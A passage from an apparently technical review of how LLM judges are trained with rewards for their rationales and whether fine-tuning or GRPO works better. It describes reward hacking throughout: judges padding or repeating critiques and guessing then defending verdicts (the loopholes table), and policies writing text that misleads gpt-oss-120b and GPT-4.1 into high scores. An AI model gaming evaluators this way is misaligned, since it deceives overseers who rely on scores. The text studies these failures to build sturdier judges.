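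In another experiment that rewarded AP alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, since the verdict no longer affected its reward. Multiplying AP by V removes the reward for any rationale that ends in the wrong verdict.

They trained two Qwen3 models with the hybrid reward and two with an outcome-only reward, keeping everything else the same:

| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
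|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | Outcome-only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| 14B | Hybrid | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| 30B | Outcome-only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| 30B | Hybrid | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The leads on JudgeBench amount to 32 and 22 of its 350 pairs. These are strong results for a change in the reward alone. But JudgeBench's labels reflect objective correctness, and RM-Bench relies on checkable answers and deliberate errors, so neither benchmark measures how well the judges assess matters of taste.

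### Did the reasons improve?

The same experiment helps with a question that *SageLM* left open, which is whether outcome-only training damages a judge's reasons or merely fails to improve them. Binghai Wang and colleagues measured Rationale Consistency before and after training:

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| After outcome-only training | 21.1% | 16.8% |
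| After hybrid training | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Outcome-only training made the reasons worse on both sets. During training, the two judges earned nearly identical rewards for verdicts that matched the labels, but the outcome-only judge recovered fewer of the experts' reasons. It also wrote more reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other. The share of such reasons was 18% before training, 62% after outcome-only training, and 0.05% after training with the hybrid reward.

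Some of these improvements follow from the reward's design. The HelpSteer3 checklists contain only faults, so praise adds nothing to a judge's reward, and training pushes the judge to drop it. Rationale Consistency is also very close to what the hybrid reward measures, although a different model did the scoring in the final test. The creative writing column is a better guide to whether the skill transfers. There the hybrid judge finished only 1.4 points above the untrained model, so the reward prevented a decline more than it taught the judge to find better reasons.

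The researchers then trained a policy with each of the two 30B judges and tested it on a newer version of Arena-Hard that has a separate creative writing section. The policy's creative writing score rose from 41.1% to 62.0% with the outcome-only judge and to 69.1% with the hybrid one, and the confidence intervals for the two judges don't overlap. On the difficult general prompts, the policy scored 19.1% with the outcome-only judge and 21.2% with the hybrid one, with overlapping intervals.

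The researchers suggest that creative prompts often contain hidden requirements, such as a word limit or a required story element, and that a judge trained to cite specific faults checks these requirements more carefully. If so, the seven-point gain may come as much from better compliance with instructions as from better writing.

### A bonus for the main critiques

A month earlier, Zongqi Wang and colleagues had proposed RM-NLHF, which adds a bonus for the rationale instead of multiplying by it. GPT-5-mini computes the F1 score between the main points of the judge's critique and those of the human one. The judge then earns:

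- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but F1 is 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and F1 is above 0.5, where λ sets the size of the bonus

The difference between a bonus and a product matters most for a right verdict with poor reasons. Suppose that six of a judge's eight rollouts reach the right verdict, four with good reasons (an AP of 0.42) and two with poor ones (an AP of 0.16). If λ is 0.5 and only the good reasons earn the bonus, GRPO produces these advantages:

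| Rollouts | Outcome-only | Product | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four right verdicts, good reasons | +0.58 | +0.95 | +0.82 |
| Two right verdicts, poor reasons | +0.58 | −0.49 | 0 |
| Two wrong verdicts | −1.73 | −1.40 | −1.63 |

Training with the product makes the two poorly argued rollouts less likely even though their verdicts are right, while training with a bonus of this size does not change their likelihood. The product is also harsher when the checklist is incomplete. If a judge picks the right answer for a valid reason that the experts overlooked, its AP can be zero, and it then earns no more under the product than a wrong answer would, but still earns 1 with the bonus.

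Both rewards also help with silent groups, because differences between the rationales can still produce a signal when all eight verdicts are right.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues pay nothing for the critique behind a wrong verdict because, in their measurements, such critiques were almost always flawed. They tested the rule by removing it, and tested the bonus by training without it. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks:

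| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | 63.4% |
| With the bonus for wrong verdicts too | 62.8% |
| Without the bonus | 61.6% |

The paper reports an average of 64.8% for RM-NLHF, but the seven scores listed for it average 63.4%. The other averages in that comparison are correct. The bonus therefore raised the average by about two points, not the three you would calculate from the printed averages. It helped most on RewardBench 2 (3.2 points) and least on the stories in *LitBench* (0.4 points).

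The bonus had a larger effect on policy training. Four other models compared answers from a policy trained with the RM-NLHF judge and a policy trained with an outcome-only judge. The RM-NLHF policy won 52% of the comparisons and lost 39%. Its answers were shorter, so it didn't win by writing more.

They also tested whether the critiques were useful to another model. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote answers using only the judge's critiques and was told to change nothing else. On a set of programming problems, the rewritten answers were right 87.2% of the time with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3% with the outcome-only judge's. On maths and open-ended prompts, the differences were 1.4 and 0.5 points. This test is a useful check on the F1 scores because it doesn't require the critiques to resemble a human's, but it works best where a critique can point to a definite bug.

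### Predicting the reward where nobody wrote a critique

In RM-NLHF's training set, only 36,000 of the 164,000 pairs had human critiques. For the rest, Zongqi Wang and colleagues trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the question, the two answers and the judge's critique. MetaRM has the same architecture as the judge, except that it outputs a number instead of text.

1. **Start from existing judgements.** The untrained judge writes eight judgements for each pair that has a human critique. MetaRM learns to predict the reward that each one earns.
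2. **Update MetaRM first.** At every step of the main training, MetaRM learns from the judge's newest critiques on pairs with human critiques.
3. **Score the other pairs.** MetaRM then predicts the bonus for pairs without human critiques. The program still checks the verdict against the label, and a wrong verdict still earns 0.
4. **Update the judge.** The judge learns from both sets of rewards.

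Constant updating matters because the judge's critiques change during training. A MetaRM that stopped learning after the first step was at first about as accurate as one that kept learning, but became less accurate. In tests where half of HelpSteer3 had critiques and half did not, the updated version beat the fixed one by 0.6 points with one base model and 0.8 with another.

A simpler approach is to give the bonus only where human critiques exist and use an outcome-only reward elsewhere. The researchers found that this did worse than ignoring the critiques altogether. They attribute this to conflicting signals, since the judge has to argue carefully to earn the full reward on some pairs but can earn it with a correct guess on others.

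MetaRM can spread the experts' blind spots to new data along with their standards. The researchers warn that the HelpSteer3 critiques, which came from one group of annotators, may not suit people from other regions or cultures. They also don't expect the method to transfer directly to fully open-ended tasks where no human critiques exist.

### Rewarding agreement between the reasons and the verdict

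Paying for agreement doesn't require any human critiques. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, trained a judge of answers about images and often saw its analysis contradict its verdict, as in *SageLM*. They added a referee, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads each output and checks that the verdict follows from the analysis. The reward is

R = result × (1 + 0.5 × agreement) + 0.5 × format

where each term is 1 or 0. In a correctly formatted output, a right verdict earns 2.0 if the analysis supports it and 1.5 if it doesn't. A wrong verdict earns 0.5 in both cases. If the formula simply added the agreement reward, a judge could earn 1.0 for a wrong verdict by defending it consistently, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid encouraging that.

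Their evidence for the agreement reward is thin. They say removing it caused so many hallucinations that they couldn't get stable test results, but they give no scores for that version and no count of contradictions with and without the reward. Their judge did well on three benchmarks, but its training included other changes too, so we can't tell from its scores what the agreement reward contributed.

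Agreement is also easy to achieve. Rewarding it can remove the most obvious fault in a rationale, but it doesn't discourage guessing, because a judge that guesses and then defends its guess earns as much as one that checks the answers. o3-mini's rationale in the advertising example would have earned the full reward.

Researchers have used similar rewards in two papers that train models to answer questions about images, not to judge responses. The same mismatch occurs in these models. *CORA* (2026) uses a small model trained to score the agreement of every rollout, which takes less compute than calling a large referee. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) adds a reward for the reasoning and counts an answer as right only if the reasoning also supports it.

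### New loopholes

Each rationale reward measures only part of what makes a rationale good, so a judge can earn a high reward while neglecting the rest. Researchers saw the first three of these loopholes in training. The other three follow from the reward formulas, and a judge might not learn to exploit them.

| What the judge earns a reward for | How it can exploit this | Seen in training? |
|---|---|---|
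| Recall of the human critique's points | Make as many criticisms as possible | Yes |
| F1 with the human critique | Repeat the same criticism | Yes |
| Average precision alone | Give a verdict that contradicts the reasons | Yes |
| Average precision × verdict | Keep adding reasons at the end of the list | Not reported |
| Agreement | Guess, then defend the guess | Not reported |
| Covering the points in a rubric | Make false claims about anything else | Not reported |

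Zongqi Wang and colleagues ran into the first problem when they rewarded recall. Suppose a human critique makes three points. A judge that makes three criticisms, two of which match, has a recall of 67%. A judge that makes twelve, three of which match, has a recall of 100%. The second judge gets a higher training reward, even though nine of its criticisms match none of the human's points. The first judge has the higher F1, at 0.67 compared with 0.40, and the second judge's F1 is too low to earn the bonus.

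To stop judges from raising their F1 by repeating one critique, the researchers told the scoring model to look for repeated arguments before comparing the critiques. This addresses the repetition they had seen, but a judge could still learn to make the same point in different words.

Average precision (AP) has a different weakness, which is that irrelevant reasons lower the score only if they come before a match. Suppose the judge with twelve criticisms has matches at ranks 2, 7 and 12. Its AP is 0.35, but would be 0.26 if it stopped after the seventh. Adding reasons to the end of the list can therefore raise the reward but never lower it. Binghai Wang and colleagues limited the number of reasons when they tested judges but not when they trained them, and they don't report whether the lists grew.

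The second model is another weak point, because the judge learns to produce whatever that model scores as a match. Checking only whether a rationale agrees with its verdict is easier than matching critiques, but *R1-Reward* used the same 7-billion-parameter model for this check that its judge started from.

### What the extra reward costs

Running the second model slows training. For the 7-billion-parameter RM-NLHF judge, a training step took 156 seconds with an outcome-only reward and 289 seconds with the critique reward and MetaRM. Scoring each critique while the judge wrote others cut this to 196 seconds, or 26% more than outcome-only training. For the 32-billion-parameter judge, the increase was 17%. The finished judge runs without the second model, so judging takes no longer.

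Human critiques are the larger expense. Binghai Wang and colleagues argue that collecting them adds little work when annotators already have to explain their choices, which many projects require to keep the labels accurate. That helps with new data but not with existing datasets that lack critiques.

### Fine-tuning on the same critiques

Both Wang teams compared their methods with outcome-only reinforcement learning, but neither team fine-tuned a judge on the human critiques that the team used as a reward. Their results show that critiques contain useful information, but not that reinforcement learning is the best way to use it.

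Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, ran the missing comparison in October 2026. They used 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques from HelpSteer3, and trained judges from two base models. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks:

| Training | Pairs | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Fine-tuning on human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4% | 65.2% |
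| Hybrid reward for verdict and reasons | 12,000 | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Outcome-only reward | 60,000 | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The second and third rows use the same critiques, but reinforcement learning scored higher than fine-tuning, by 4.5 points with Qwen and 1.4 with Gemma. The fine-tuned Qwen judge did worse than it had before training.

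One likely reason is that fine-tuning teaches the judge to copy an annotator's wording, including its brevity and any quirks. The hybrid reward instead depends only on whether the judge makes the same points, so the judge can keep its own way of reasoning. Annotators may also write too little for a model to learn how they reached their conclusions.

Li and colleagues didn't train an outcome-only judge on the 12,000 pairs alone, so the hybrid reward's lead over fine-tuning could come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the reward for reasons. More than half of its lead with Qwen comes from RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, which contain many questions with checkable answers. On WQ-Arena, a test of general writing, fine-tuning and the hybrid reward scored within 0.2 points of each other with both models. On *LitBench*, the hybrid reward led by 3.0 and 2.1 points, but with Gemma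 it scored below the untrained model.

The results also suggest that the earlier gains depend on the setting. Outcome-only training matched or beat the hybrid reward when it had five times as many pairs, so extra labels can make up for missing critiques. When RM-NLHF and outcome-only training used the same 60,000 pairs, RM-NLHF scored 0.3 points higher with Qwen and 0.2 lower with Gemma. It may have helped less because it had only a third as many human critiques as in the original experiments.

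EnGRICH itself keeps more of what the critiques contain. Its *rubric generator* learns from the human critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. A second component, the *verifier*, then labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. A right verdict earns 1 plus a bonus in proportion to

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. With four points, two matches and two omissions give 0.67. If the judge gets one of those two points wrong instead of leaving it out, q falls to 0.57, so a false statement costs more than silence.

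EnGRICH also uses the rubric when all of the judge's verdicts on a pair are wrong, which would normally leave the group with no training signal. The judge sees the rubric and the labels for one of its failed critiques, but not the right answer, and tries again. If the new verdict is right, the new attempt replaces the failed one, and training continues as if the judge had written it unaided. This way, GRPO doesn't depend on the judge reaching a right verdict by itself.

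When Li and colleagues removed the bonus from the Gemma judge but kept the second attempts, its average fell by 2.2 points. The share of right verdicts with flawed critiques rose from 17% to 26%. Removing the second attempts instead lowered the average by 1.0 point.

The rubric generator, like MetaRM, had to keep learning. When the researchers froze it after its initial training, the judge averaged 66.7%, below the 67.4% from outcome-only training. Using the bonus and second attempts only on pairs with human critiques gave 67.4%, no improvement over outcome-only training. A reward for reasons can therefore fail to help, or even make the judge worse, if it covers only part of the data or relies on an outdated model. EnGRICH's lead may also come partly from Qwen3.7-Max, the stronger model that turned the human critiques into rubrics for the initial training.

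To test the judges' usefulness, the researchers used the Gemma versions to train a 4-billion-parameter policy. Its creative writing score on Arena-Hard rose from 15.2% to 19.2% with the outcome-only judge, 18.9% with the hybrid one, 19.7% with RM-NLHF and 21.4% with EnGRICH. The hybrid reward's seven-point advantage on creative writing didn't reappear, although its judge was trained on a fifth as many pairs as the outcome-only one. The researchers didn't train a policy with the fine-tuned judge, so it remains unknown whether its lower benchmark scores would have led to a weaker policy.

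## Is it better to fine-tune first and use reinforcement learning second?

Many judges built since 2025 are first fine-tuned on written judgements and then trained with reinforcement learning on labels. This combination usually scores highest on benchmarks, though it sometimes beats the better single method by less than a point. Fine-tuning can also have effects that benchmark scores don't measure. In an experiment at Meta, judges with nearly equal test scores produced very different policies, depending on whether the judges had first been fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning.

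### What each stage is meant to add

The usual recipe has three steps:

1. **Collect reasoning.** A stronger model judges some of the training examples and explains its verdicts. Developers typically discard judgements with the wrong verdict, or tell the model the right one in advance.
2. **Fine-tune.** The small judge learns to reproduce these judgements.
3. **Reinforce.** The judge trains with GRPO on labels alone, usually with a larger set of examples.

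Fine-tuning can add reasons that the judge would never have written, and GRPO can then discourage reasons that lead to wrong verdicts. A pairwise judge rarely needs fine-tuning just to give GRPO some right verdicts to reinforce, because even a judge that guesses gets all eight rollouts wrong only 0.4% of the time (0.5⁸). Fine-tuning is therefore mainly useful for improving the reasoning before the verdict.

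Fine-tuning first can also make reinforcement learning more stable. *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* (2025) describes a model that rates search results for a Chinese social media platform. When its developers applied reinforcement learning directly, the model often failed to follow their multi-step instructions, so they fine-tuned it on a stronger model's reasoning first. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Without fine-tuning, the judge's reward rose for most of the training and then dropped sharply near the end, whereas with fine-tuning it rose smoothly throughout.

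They also compare what the two versions wrote about a pair of answers on the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A was a bare list of 11 symptoms, while B explained the disease and described seven. The judge trained only with reinforcement learning chose A because it was comprehensive and clearly organised. The two-stage judge gave accuracy the most weight, objected to two items in A's list and correctly chose B. Its reasons were more specific but not entirely sound, because one of the items it rejected was vision loss, which sickle-cell disease can cause by damaging the retina.

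### Fine-tuning alone, reinforcement learning alone, and both

Four projects trained the same base model in all three ways. *Think-J* and *RM-R1* are general-purpose judges from May 2025. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) trained a judge to resist misleading features such as a confident tone or irrelevant citations. De Oliveira and colleagues trained the biomedical judge that reinforcement learning alone had made worse.

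| Judge and test | Untrained | Fine-tuning only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Think-J*, 8B, RewardBench | 68.8 | 76.5 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| *RM-R1*, 32B, RewardBench | 85.8 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, 7B, RewardBench | 68.3 | 68.8 | 76.2 | 79.7 |
| *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, 7B, RMB | 59.3 | 62.3 | 58.9 | 60.7 |
| De Oliveira and colleagues, 8B, biomedical | 75 | 79 | 69 | 81 |

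The combination came first in four of the five rows. In the fifth, RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, fine-tuning alone did best and reinforcement learning alone scored slightly below the untrained model. The same 7-billion-parameter judge gained 8 to 12 points from reinforcement learning alone on RewardBench, JudgeBench and RM-Bench, where more of the answers can be checked. The pattern is similar in *RM-R1*, where adding reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned judge raised its score by 2.4 points on RewardBench and 2.8 on RM-Bench, but by only 1.0 on RMB.

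Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but the gap in their results looks small. The full recipe, which fine-tunes first, gained 5.6 points on RewardBench. Reinforcement learning alone gained 5.0 with the same prompt, which tells the judge to write a rubric for chat questions and to solve reasoning questions itself. The remaining difference came mostly from easy chat questions, where reinforcement learning alone lowered the score from 95.8 to 92.3 and fine-tuning first kept it at 95.3. On reasoning questions, the judge without fine-tuning scored 1.1 points higher.

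The amount of data also affects whether fine-tuning alone or reinforcement learning alone works better. *Think-J* fine-tuned on 707 examples and used about 9,800 in total, *RM-R1* fine-tuned on about 9,000 examples from a much larger set, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* fine-tuned on about 1,200. Reinforcement learning alone did better on RewardBench in all three, but fine-tuning had far less data. De Oliveira and colleagues used about 48,000 judgements written by Claude for fine-tuning and 27,000 pairs for reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning alone did better by ten points.

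In the biomedical study, even the two-point gain from adding reinforcement learning depends on how you average the results. De Oliveira and colleagues weighted their five tests equally, although the largest had 1,273 comparisons and the smallest 187. If every comparison counts equally, the fine-tuned judge and the two-stage judge are both right about 79% of the time. Reinforcement learning made the judge better at assessing extracted trial details and medical calculations, but lowered its accuracy on the largest set of exam questions from 82% to 78%. It also made the judge more dependable, since unreadable verdicts fell from 2.8% to 1.6% of its errors.

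### A poor first stage can be worse than none

In *Think-J*, whether fine-tuning first helped depended on the length of the reasoning used. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a long chain of reasoning for each of the 707 examples, followed by a short explanation that summarised it. The judge scored 80.8 with reinforcement learning alone and 84.1 when it was first fine-tuned on the short explanations. When the researchers kept the long reasoning in the fine-tuning data, the score was 78.7. They suggest that a general judge usually needs to identify one decisive factor, so long reasoning makes the later training harder.

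*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tested four versions of the first stage. All except the untrained model then went through the same reinforcement learning. The researchers measured how often a right verdict became wrong after they added a misleading feature to the pair, so a lower rate is better.

| First stage | Right verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|
| No training at all | 26.9% |
| None, reinforcement learning only | 12.7% |
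| Labels only | 14.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.1% |
| Reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from GPT-4o | 10.8% |

Two of the four types of initial fine-tuning led to worse results than reinforcement learning alone. The model fine-tuned only on labels had learned to give a verdict without reasoning, which the researchers say made it harder for reinforcement learning to find good reasoning. GPT-4o may have given the best result partly because it had also written many of the misleading answers in the training data. Each result in the table comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

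Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's reasoning without reinforcement learning hardly helped, as the judge still changed 26.4% of its correct verdicts. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining GRPO with training pairs that contained misleading features. When trained on ordinary pairs, the two-stage judge still changed 20.7% of its correct verdicts.

*RM-R1* also compares two versions of the second stage. Chen and colleagues took the judge fine-tuned on reasoning and trained it further with either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on labels alone, using the same data for both. The results were almost equal on RewardBench (91.4 and 91.2). On RMB, however, the judge's score rose from 72.0 to 73.0 after reinforcement learning but fell to 65.4 after label-only fine-tuning, which undid most of what the judge had gained from the reasoning.

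### Can the judge supply its own reasoning?

The first stage doesn't necessarily need a stronger teacher. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TIR-Judge, a judge that can write and run code, for example to count the words in an answer. One version was fine-tuned on about 10,000 judgements by Gemini 2.5 Flash before reinforcement learning. The other started with reinforcement learning, then alternated between fine-tuning on its own judgements, selected by rejection sampling, and more reinforcement learning. Its judgements were kept only if they had the right verdict, working code and the correct format.

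The version without a teacher matched the version with one overall and beat it by 1.2% at 4 billion parameters. This is good evidence that a teacher is optional for this kind of judge. It doesn't show that fine-tuning is optional, because both versions alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Running code gives this judge a reliable way to check some of its claims. A judge of short stories has no equivalent, so its own successful judgements are more likely to include lucky guesses.

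### A strong judge trains smaller ones

Benchmarks measure whether a judge picks the better existing answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Yixin Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale went further and tested what happens when policies train against judges built in different ways.

They treated gpt-oss-120b as the source of truth. It scored answers to general chat prompts from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples for judges based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges learned by label-only fine-tuning. Others learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores, then trained with GRPO. For a score ŝ and a reference score s, the GRPO reward was

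r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

with −1 for an invalid score. The 81 is the largest possible squared error, 9². A third group had only the GRPO stage and never saw gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

The researchers measured agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 held-out examples, using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Training | 4B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
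| GRPO only | 85.10 | 85.99 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning, then GRPO | 85.94 | 89.34 |

Fine-tuning on the reasoning first made a difference of 0.8 points for the smaller judge and 3.4 for the larger one. Liu and colleagues found that the GRPO stage mainly fixed formatting. After fine-tuning, 5% to 10% of the judges' outputs were unusable, for example because the judge repeated itself without stopping, and GRPO reduced this to less than 1%. Judging by the training times in the paper, GRPO used several times as much computing as the fine-tuning.

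The modest effect fits the theory. Fine-tuning on 164,000 examples had already trained the judges to reason like gpt-oss-120b, so few systematic mistakes remained for GRPO to correct. *Think-J* used only 707 examples for fine-tuning, which left much more room for improvement through reinforcement learning.

### What happened to the policies

Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The small judge scored every answer during training. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b also scored the policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

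Nearly every policy eventually earned close to the maximum score from its own judge. With GRPO-only judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell while the training judge's scores kept rising, which is the classic sign of reward hacking.

Policies trained against the two-stage judges continued to score well with gpt-oss-120b. Their scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. When the researchers read more than 100 outputs from the best-scoring policy, they found that it consistently produced text that misled gpt-oss-120b, as well as the small judge, into giving high scores. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn against this behaviour, but it still gave high scores.

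The text also earned undeserved high scores from a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This placed a small model from 2024 above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, and close to o3. The other two policies did not do as well on that benchmark. The score alone would have suggested that the two-stage judge had produced an excellent writer. Other researchers report creative writing gains for judges with a hybrid reward, but those gains also rest on an LLM judge's verdicts and would be more convincing if people had read the answers too.

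### Why the agreement scores gave no warning

The agreement scores can't predict which policies kept the strong judge's approval. The 4B two-stage judge scored 85.94 and the 8B GRPO-only judge scored 85.99, yet the policies trained against them ended up on opposite sides. The full set of judges makes the mismatch clearer:

| Judge | Agreement | Did its policies keep gpt-oss-120b's approval? |
|---|---|---|
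| Labels only, 14B | 87.82 | No |
| Labels only, with rubrics, 14B | 89.72 | No |
| GRPO only, 4B | 85.10 | No |
| GRPO only, 8B | 85.99 | No |
| Fine-tuned on short reasoning, 8B | 79.88 | No |
| Fine-tuned on medium reasoning, 8B | 85.99 | In part |
| Fine-tuned on long reasoning, then GRPO, 4B | 85.94 | Yes, by misleading it |
| Fine-tuned on long reasoning, then GRPO, 8B | 89.34 | Yes, by misleading it |

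The judge with the highest agreement in the table still produced policies that failed. For each prompt, gpt-oss-120b had written it a rubric setting out what a good answer should contain. Rubrics raised the agreement of an untrained 14B judge from 41.73 to 60.90, and that of a trained one by about two points, but they didn't prevent reward hacking. Having the criteria was evidently no substitute for learning how the strong judge applied them to an answer.

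Judges fine-tuned on longer reasoning produced better policies. The judges fine-tuned on short, medium and long reasoning wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens on average. Policies trained against the short-reasoning judge reached high rewards fastest, but their ratings from the strong judge fell the most. The medium-reasoning judge produced better policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but those from the long-reasoning judge were rated higher. Larger label-only judges delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. With a judge of only 1.7 billion parameters, even the two-stage recipe failed, although the decline was less severe than with labels alone.

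An agreement score is an average over a small set of ordinary answers, written by other models before the policy existed. Training pushes the policy toward whatever its judge overrates. Suppose a judge badly overrates one answer in a thousand. A random test of 738 answers has a 48% chance (0.999⁷³⁸) of containing no such answer, and a single one would barely change the score. Over 1,200 steps, the policies in this experiment generated at least 1.2 million answers. At the same rate, the judge would badly overrate about 1,200 of them, and GRPO would reinforce each one.

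The researchers repeated the experiment with pairwise judges, using one policy. The judge trained on labels alone agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90.0% of pairs, and the two-stage judge on 94.8%. As before, only the policy trained against the two-stage judge kept scoring well with the strong judge, and it did so by writing misleading text. This policy did even better on Arena-Hard, scoring 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult general prompts, about the same as o3.

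### The same model taught, labelled and graded

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the strong judge's reasoning is essential for training an effective judge. The evidence is strong if "effective" means winning gpt-oss-120b's approval, as they define it. The result held for pointwise and pairwise judges and for several policies. It doesn't show whether the two-stage judges are better at recognising good answers, because gpt-oss-120b wrote the reasoning, supplied the labels and graded the policies.

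That overlap suggests a less flattering explanation: a small judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b probably also learns to make the same scoring errors. When a policy finds text that the small judge overrates, gpt-oss-120b is likely to overrate it too, so the policy's scores stay high. A GRPO-only judge makes different errors, and gpt-oss-120b can give low scores to text that exploits them. Both kinds of policy could be equally useless to a person, even though gpt-oss-120b would give low scores only to the one trained against the GRPO-only judge.

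It's also possible that the reasoning made the small judges more robust. If it removed their simplest weaknesses, the policies would have had to find text that fools LLM judges in general. This fits with GPT-4.1 also being fooled. Both explanations could be partly true. To distinguish them, researchers could fine-tune the small judges on one model's reasoning and have a different model, or preferably people, grade the policies throughout training. Human grading would also show whether the slow improvement in the first 700 steps was real.

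As in *SageLM*, the judges that learned from written reasoning also had more information than the others, so the results don't show that fine-tuning is the only way to use that information. Liu and colleagues don't report training policies against judges that were fine-tuned but not trained with GRPO. Since GRPO mainly fixed formatting, those judges might have produced similar policies, apart from the noise that unusable outputs would add to the reward.

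### Which judges do policies exploit, and how soon?

*Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review of 58 studies, confirms that a judge's error rate is a poor guide to how safely it can train a policy. The most important factor is whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors. In one study, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of its maths questions still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% without errors. In another, a single error that the policy could trigger at will reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Random errors mostly cancel out over many rollouts, but a policy can repeatedly exploit an error it has learned to trigger.

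Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which weakness a policy would exploit first. Their judges compare answers to maths problems with a known solution. Before training, the researchers calculated the *exposure* of each of 14 kinds of worthless answer:

exposure = N × p × a

N is the number of answers per training step (256 here), p is the share of the policy's answers that are of this kind, and a is how often the judge accepts them. If 1% of the answers are of one kind and the judge accepts 80% of those, the exposure is 256 × 0.01 × 0.8, or about two undeserved rewards per step. In all 12 main runs where a policy exploited its judge, it first exploited the kind with the highest exposure. In only six of those runs was this also the kind that the judge accepted most often.

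Two of the judges, a base model and its fine-tuned version, show that fine-tuning can make a judge more accurate but worse as a reward. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% versus 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the base model in only one. Fine-tuning had made the judge more likely to accept some worthless answers. It accepted the two most important kinds on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the base model. This is only one pair of small judges, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning always has this effect.

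Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where a worthless answer is often the only one of eight that the judge accepts. GRPO then gives that answer an advantage of +2.65, compared with +0.58 when the judge accepts six. Lyu and colleagues had to plant worthless answers in the policy's earlier training to make them common enough to study, and a policy trained without them showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The method is therefore better at predicting which known weakness a policy will exploit first than whether an ordinary policy will find one.

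The choice of base model can matter too. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school maths problems against ready-made judges. The judges received each solution without the right answer and output yes or no without reasoning. The table gives the results for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. Accuracy is the chance that the judge rated a random right solution above a random wrong one before training. "Fooled" is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted late in training, counting only the share that it would have rejected at the start.

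| Judge | Accuracy | Steps until 30% fooled | Fooled late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 49 | 37% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 23 | 67% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.829 | 17 | 85% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.759 | 13 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 98% |

The three largest judges are about the same size, but the policy fooled one of them more than twice as often as another. Under the 1B judge, the policy's own accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 2%, while the judge came to accept all its answers. Across all 12 combinations of judge and policy, more accurate judges were fooled less (a correlation of −0.69, with a plausible range from −0.94 to −0.14). There was no clear evidence that the policy took longer to start fooling more accurate judges.

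Accuracy protected Wang's judges but not Lyu and colleagues' fine-tuned judge, probably because the policies exploited different kinds of error. Wang's policies mostly fooled their judges with fluent solutions containing an ordinary mistake, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. An accuracy test on ordinary solutions includes many such mistakes, so it measures how well a judge catches them. The usual tests contain nothing like the worthless answers in Lyu and colleagues' experiment or the misleading text in Liu and colleagues'. To find out whether a judge is ready to train a policy, a developer therefore has to test it on answers that policies write while training against it, and have people read some of those answers.
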